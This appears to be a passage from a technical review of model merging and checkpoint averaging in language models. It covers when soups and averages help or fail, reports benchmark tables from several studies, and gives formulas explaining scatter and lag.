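Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a mean pass@1 of 50%. With four samples per problem, the first model's mean pass@4 is 94%, but the second's is still 50%, because it keeps giving the same answers.

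Long fine-tuning pushed models towards the second pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on mathematics problems for ten passes through the data, and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 kept rising during training, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. The Gemma model's final answers, sequences of arithmetic steps and wording all became less varied.

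Averaging the last checkpoint equally with the one from after the first pass almost completely reversed the fall in pass@k and also raised pass@1. When answers were chosen from several samples by majority vote or with a reward model, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint on MATH-500.

Raising the sampling temperature did not work as well. It made the solutions more varied and improved pass@k, but more of the individual solutions were wrong, so pass@k never reached the averaged model's level. Dang and colleagues explain this with a bound on the mean pass@k over all problems:

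mean pass@k ≤ 1 − (E² + V)^(k/2)

where E is the mean error rate on a single attempt and V is the variance of ρ across problems. A higher temperature lowered V but raised E, whereas averaging lowered both.

Dang and colleagues' result is evidence about variety. It doesn't directly test calibration, because they didn't measure ECE. They averaged two checkpoints from one SFT run, rather than mixing in the base model or combining separately tuned models, so a lightly tuned checkpoint can be enough to restore variety. This could avoid some of the loss of instruction-following in Hu and colleagues' mixtures, but Dang and colleagues tested only mathematics.

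The variety also helped in later training. Reinforcement learning reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from the last checkpoint or an early one. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with several equally good strategies, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty eventually converges to one of them. With the penalty, it keeps the good strategies in their original proportions but can't make them more varied. A developer who wants varied solutions from the final policy should therefore restore the variety before reinforcement learning.

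## When averaging fails

The valley arithmetic in the first section predicts that averaging won't help in two cases. If a ridge in the loss separates the models, their average lands on the ridge. If the models are nearly identical, they have no separate errors for averaging to cancel. Studies published since September 2025 contain examples of both, as well as averages that failed because some of the models being averaged were out of date.

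### Models with no training in common

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how to get the best model from a limited amount of text when computing power is no constraint. They pre-trained several models with 300 million weights on the same 200 million tokens, each with its own random starting weights and data order. An ensemble of these models beat a single one, but a soup was useless:

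| Model | ARC-Easy (%) | PIQA (%) | SciQ (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 25 | 50 | 25 | about 33 |
| Single model | 44.4 | 63.0 | 68.1 | 58.5 |
| Ensemble of four | 48.4 | 65.9 | 73.1 | 62.5 |
| Soup of two | 26.6 | 54.8 | 24.7 | 35.4 |
| Soup of four | 25.0 | 55.3 | 23.9 | 34.7 |

Every ingredient was a working model, and the ensemble's score shows that their predictions combined well. The damage came from mixing the weights.

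The researchers then repeated the comparison with models that started from the same weights. They trained eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a pre-trained Meta model, on four billion tokens of mathematical text, going through the text four times.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | MathQA (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.2 | 6.9 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| One further-trained copy | 44.1 | 19.7 | 42.6 | 35.5 |
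| Ensemble of eight | 53.0 | 23.5 | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| Soup of eight | 55.0 | 23.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |

This time the soup scored almost six points higher than the single copy. It also scored slightly higher than the ensemble, as did soups of two and four, although most of the lead came from GSM8K. The soup of eight also beat a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens of the same collection, which had a mean of 39.2%. The soup used less data but not less computation, because eight copies going through four billion tokens four times process 128 billion tokens.

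Kim and colleagues suggest that averaging works only when the models lie in the same low-loss region, and that separately pre-trained models end up in different ones. They offer this as an intuition, but didn't measure the loss between the models. Their two experiments also differ in model size, data and learning rate, which was a hundred times lower in the second. The explanation is still convincing, because Frankle and colleagues varied only the amount of shared training and found that, with enough of it, the loss barrier between image classifiers disappeared.

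Developers with separately pre-trained models can use distillation instead. In the same study, a single model with 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by the members of an eight-model ensemble, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss.

### Unrelated fine-tunes of one base model

Averaging models that share a base will likely produce a working model, but that model may still not be useful. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested this on models that different people had tuned for different purposes. For each of four base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B), they collected 12 public fine-tunes. They merged 15 random groups of each size (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models), then merged all 12. They scored each merge on 16 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning.

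Only a quarter of the fine-tunes used as ingredients beat their own base model on this measure, and the fine-tunes as a group scored an average of 1.1 points below it.

The researchers compared six merging methods. Task Arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base model. Model Stock averages the models and moves the result back towards the base. TIES drops small or conflicting changes. The other three split the changes into patterns of different strengths, as MonoSoup does. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest patterns from each model and removes the overlap between them. Iso-C gives all the patterns in the combined change the same strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak ones. The table shows the mean change in accuracy from the base model, in points, across the four base models.

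| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Plain Task Arithmetic was the only method with reliable gains of any size. All of its merges of six or more models beat the base model, though these merges are far from independent, since any two groups of ten drawn from 12 models share at least eight. Model Stock and TIES hardly changed the base model. For TIES, this is partly because the researchers kept only the largest 10% of each model's changes and then multiplied the merged change by 0.1.

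A small improvement shared by all the task vectors could explain how models that are mostly worse than the base combine into one that is better. Suppose each task vector contains this improvement plus changes of its own that do more harm than good on these benchmarks. Adding n task vectors makes the shared part n times as long, but if the unshared parts are perpendicular, their sum is only √n times as long as one of them. The shared improvement therefore grows relative to the rest, which fits the steady rise in Task Arithmetic's scores.

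Averaging improves the same ratio, but the study is only indirect evidence about averages. Hitit and colleagues left out model soups, which they expected to perform much like simple averaging, and their printed formula for Task Arithmetic adds the task vectors without dividing by their number. A uniform soup of 12 models would move the weights in the same direction but only a twelfth as far.

TSV-Merge and Iso-C failed because they moved the weights too far from the base model, typically a distance of 100 to more than 300, while the other methods stayed within about 50. The researchers suspect that the larger moves took the model out of the base model's low-loss region. They found that accuracy fell as distance grew, but they report no measurements of the loss between the base and merged models.

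The study also claims that Task Arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models, but the numbers behind this claim are inconsistent. According to the same table, 75% of the Qwen3 4B fine-tunes and 17% of the fine-tunes of each Llama model scored higher than the "best" one, so the reference models in these comparisons were not the best fine-tunes. The comparison is clear only for Llama 3.1 8B, where the merge of all 12 fine-tunes scored 0.58 points below a reference that two of them had beaten. The gains over the base models don't depend on this comparison.

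A developer that merges its own runs is in a much better position than someone who merges public fine-tunes. Its runs usually share a goal and a prompt format, and they are likely to improve on the starting model at that goal, as the copy of Llama 3.2 3B trained on mathematical text did. The developer can also leave out a bad run, as the greedy soup does, or retrain a specialist that merges badly, as Cohere did. Someone who downloads 12 public models can leave some out but can't change how they were trained. The weak results for public fine-tunes are therefore a poor guide to how well merging will work on a laboratory's own sweep.

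### Checkpoints that are too alike

Checkpoints from one run are almost certain to connect, but late in training they may differ too little for averaging to matter. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training*, using Villanova 2B, a family of models with about two billion weights. At three points in pre-training, they averaged 15 checkpoints spaced four billion tokens apart, once from a run with a constant learning rate and once from one whose rate had decayed. The scores are mean accuracies on common-sense, science and multilingual tests.

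| Tokens (billions) | Constant rate, last checkpoint (%) | Constant rate, average (%) | Decayed, last checkpoint (%) | Decayed, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 629 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,342 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| 2,306 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 57.3 |

Averaging added 1.6 or 1.7 points at a constant learning rate but only 0.1 to 0.4 after decay. For Olmo 3 7B, averaging 5, 10 or 15 checkpoints raised the score by 1.0 to 1.4 points early in the run, when the learning rate was still high, but left it unchanged at the end. The German-English model's merges also gained almost nothing at a low learning rate.

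The researchers then measured the typical distance between the weights of two checkpoints about eight billion tokens apart. This distance stayed level while the learning rate was constant and shrank as the learning rate decayed. Across the decay phases they examined, the gain from averaging had a correlation of 0.925 with this distance. This doesn't establish that distance causes the gain, because the learning rate affects both. A lower rate brings the checkpoints closer together and also removes much of the noise from the last checkpoint, which leaves the average less room to improve on it.

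Adding variety to the checkpoints should restore the gain from averaging if a lack of variety is the whole problem. Curci and colleagues tried this by adding a little random noise to every checkpoint, making three noisy averages and averaging those. They report small improvements over ordinary averaging, but the valley arithmetic gives no reason to expect any. The noise makes each checkpoint worse, and the final model is almost the same as the ordinary average because the 45 separate noise samples in it nearly cancel.

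The noise experiment is more useful as a measure of how much the scores vary by chance. Each dose of noise was a thousandth of the typical size of a weight, and averaging 45 doses shrinks the noise nearly sevenfold. Yet this random change moved the mean accuracy of the decayed models by up to 0.4 points. Most of the other remedies, including TIES and spherical interpolation, gained about as little over ordinary averaging, so chance could explain those gains too.

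Averaging models that were trained differently helped slightly. When the team decayed the learning rate three times on different data mixtures, the final models scored 56.7%, 57.1% and 57.1%, and the averaged model scored 57.4%. With three different decay schedules, the models scored 53.7%, 53.6% and 53.4%, and the averaged model scored 53.9%. Both gains are within the range of the noise experiment, but they have a plausible cause, since models trained on different data can make different errors, as Limite 1B's three runs seem to have done.

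### Checkpoints that are too far apart

Spacing the checkpoints more widely makes them more varied, but it also brings in older ones. The public checkpoints of SmolLM3 are 94.4 billion tokens apart, about 24 times as far as Villanova's. At a constant learning rate, averaging five of them gained 1.3 points, ten gained 1.0 and 15 gained only 0.1. At the end of the decay phase, averaging five, ten and 15 lost 0.1, 0.9 and 1.4 points. Many of the differences between these checkpoints were things the model had learned since the older ones were saved.

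Wang and colleagues, whose corrected shares make an average imitate learning-rate decay more closely, derive the size of this error. For small steps of plain gradient descent,

plain average − decayed model ≈ h² × D × (curvature × slope)

where h is the step size, and the curvature and slope are those of the loss at the oldest checkpoint. In a valley this points uphill, so the plain average lags behind the model that a real decay would have produced. D depends only on the fractions s that the average keeps of each update:

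D = sum over all pairs of updates i < j of sⱼ × (1 − sᵢ)

For a uniform average of four checkpoints, the fractions are ¾, ½ and ¼, and D is 0.3125. In the earlier one-weight example, with a step size of 0.5 and a starting slope of 1, the formula gives a lag of 0.078. The true lag was 0.059, so the approximation is rough for steps that large.

For a uniform average of n checkpoints, D is (n² − 1)(n − 2) / (24n). This is 3.3 for ten checkpoints and about 63 for 40, so at a fixed spacing, going from ten to 40 makes the leading error 19 times larger. The shortest and longest windows that the team tested on OpenEuroLLM Prelude held ten and 40 checkpoints, and the uncorrected averages failed badly in the longest. The formula assumes a simpler optimiser and smaller steps than real pre-training uses, so it explains the direction of that failure better than its size.

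### Scatter across the valley and lag along it

Both failures of checkpoint averaging fit the earlier analogy of a run bouncing its way down a canyon. In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this motion in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights. They measured the loss along the straight line between checkpoints 500 steps apart and found that it was clearly lower at the midpoint than at either end, as one would expect if the two checkpoints sat on opposite walls. When they averaged eight checkpoints at a time before measuring, the loss fell steadily from each average to the next, because averaging had removed the bouncing but kept the progress down the canyon.

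They also prove how much of the bouncing an average removes in a simplified version of this canyon. Take one direction across it with curvature λ, a learning rate η and random noise of size σ in every step. The scatter of a single checkpoint around the floor has the variance

v = ησ² / (2λ − ηλ²)

and the average of N checkpoints, saved T steps apart, has a variance of at most

(v / N) × (1 + 2ε / (1 − ε)), with ε = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ

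Here ε is the fraction of one checkpoint's displacement that remains at the next. If ηλ = 0.01 and the checkpoints are 500 steps apart, ε is below 0.01, and averaging eight of them reduces the variance to about 13% of a single checkpoint's, almost the full eightfold reduction. If the learning rate is then cut to a tenth, a single checkpoint has about a tenth of the scatter, but ε rises to 0.61, and the bound for the average of eight is 51% of the new single-checkpoint variance. Learning rate decay leaves less scatter to remove and makes the checkpoints too similar for averaging to remove it efficiently.

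Scatter and lag can be put into a single condition. With a loss of w²/2, let b be the expected distance of the newest checkpoint from the minimum and B that of the average, which is larger because the older checkpoints had made less progress. If the checkpoints scatter independently with variance v, the average has the lower expected loss when

B² − b² < v × (1 − 1/N)

The left side is the penalty from lag, and the right side is the scatter that averaging removes. Suppose b = 0.1, B = 0.15, v = 0.04 and N = 10. The newest checkpoint then has an expected loss of 0.025, and the average has 0.013. If decay cuts v to 0.004 and nothing else changes, the newest checkpoint's expected loss falls to 0.007 but the average's falls only to 0.011, so the average is now worse.

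So the models must be close enough to share a loss valley, and different enough that averaging cancels more error than it introduces. The inequality covers only the second requirement, because it assumes a single valley. The soups of separately pre-trained models failed the first, so more variety could not have helped them. Averaging cancels differences in noise, but differences in how much the models have learned cause lag, and differences in what they have learned can cause the dilution that Cohere faced.

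Whether an average succeeds also depends on what it is compared with. In Wang and colleagues' tests on SmolLM3 and Prelude, averages with corrected shares beat the mean score of their own checkpoints in 105 of 108 comparisons by type of ability. Task by task, they beat the latest checkpoint in 219 of 270 comparisons, but the best checkpoint for that task in only 147. Which checkpoint scores best on a task is partly luck, and a developer couldn't have picked it without testing every checkpoint on every task.

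### The case for flatness

A rival explanation is that averages work because they lie in flatter regions, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. Zhou and colleagues trace this explanation to several earlier studies, including Izmailov and colleagues' work on stochastic weight averaging. Flatness could matter because the loss surface for new data differs slightly from the one for the training data. If the minimum shifts a little between the two, the loss rises less for a model in a flat region than for one in a sharp region.

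But the gain in the loss itself comes from the steep directions, where scatter raises the loss more. If the loss is cw²/2, where c is the curvature, averaging lowers the expected loss by c/2 times the variance it removes. In a perfectly flat direction, c is zero and averaging gains nothing. Similarly, in the approximation that compares soups with ensembles, upward curvature between two models favours the soup.

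An average can also look flatter just because it is closer to the minimum. On the curve w²/2, moving 0.5 away from w = 0 raises the loss by 0.125, while moving the same distance outwards from w = 0.6 raises it by 0.425, even though the curvature is the same everywhere. A test that shifts the weights by a fixed amount and measures the rise in loss would therefore make the model nearer the minimum look flatter. Flatness measured this way could be a result of cancelling the scatter in the weights rather than a separate reason for the improvement.

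Zhou and colleagues object that the flatness account leaves out the path of training. Their method, Extra-Merge, finds the main direction in which recent averages have been moving and continues past the latest one until the loss on held-out text stops improving. This reached a lower loss than averaging alone in models with 124 million to two billion weights, including during decay, when the plain average had lost its advantage over the latest checkpoint. If averaging worked by finding the centre of a flat minimum, moving past the average should gain little. The result fits better with the view that averaging removes oscillation but leaves the model behind where training is heading.

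Some of their other evidence is weaker. They found that more than 94% of the variation among five consecutive averages lay along a single line, and took this as a sign of steady progress. But consecutive averages shared seven of their eight checkpoints, and with that overlap, even a random walk in a very large number of dimensions would have put about 96% of the variation on one line. On Pythia-12B, an older public model, extrapolating raised the mean score on four benchmarks from 57.07% for the plain average to 57.47%, but the researchers used the same score to decide how far to extrapolate.

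Flatness probably helps with the first requirement, closeness. By the bound in the first section, the flatter the loss between two models, the further apart they can be before averaging hurts performance. Flatness may also help a model handle unfamiliar data after fine-tuning, when it has trained on a small set of examples many times and the gap between its performance on training data and on new data is wide. In pre-training, most text appears only once or a few times, so that gap is smaller and there is less for flatness to explain. Cancelled scatter accounts for the gains and losses of checkpoint averaging without any effect from flatness. To show that flatness has an additional effect, researchers would have to compare averaged and single models with the same training loss and find that the flatter ones do better on new data.
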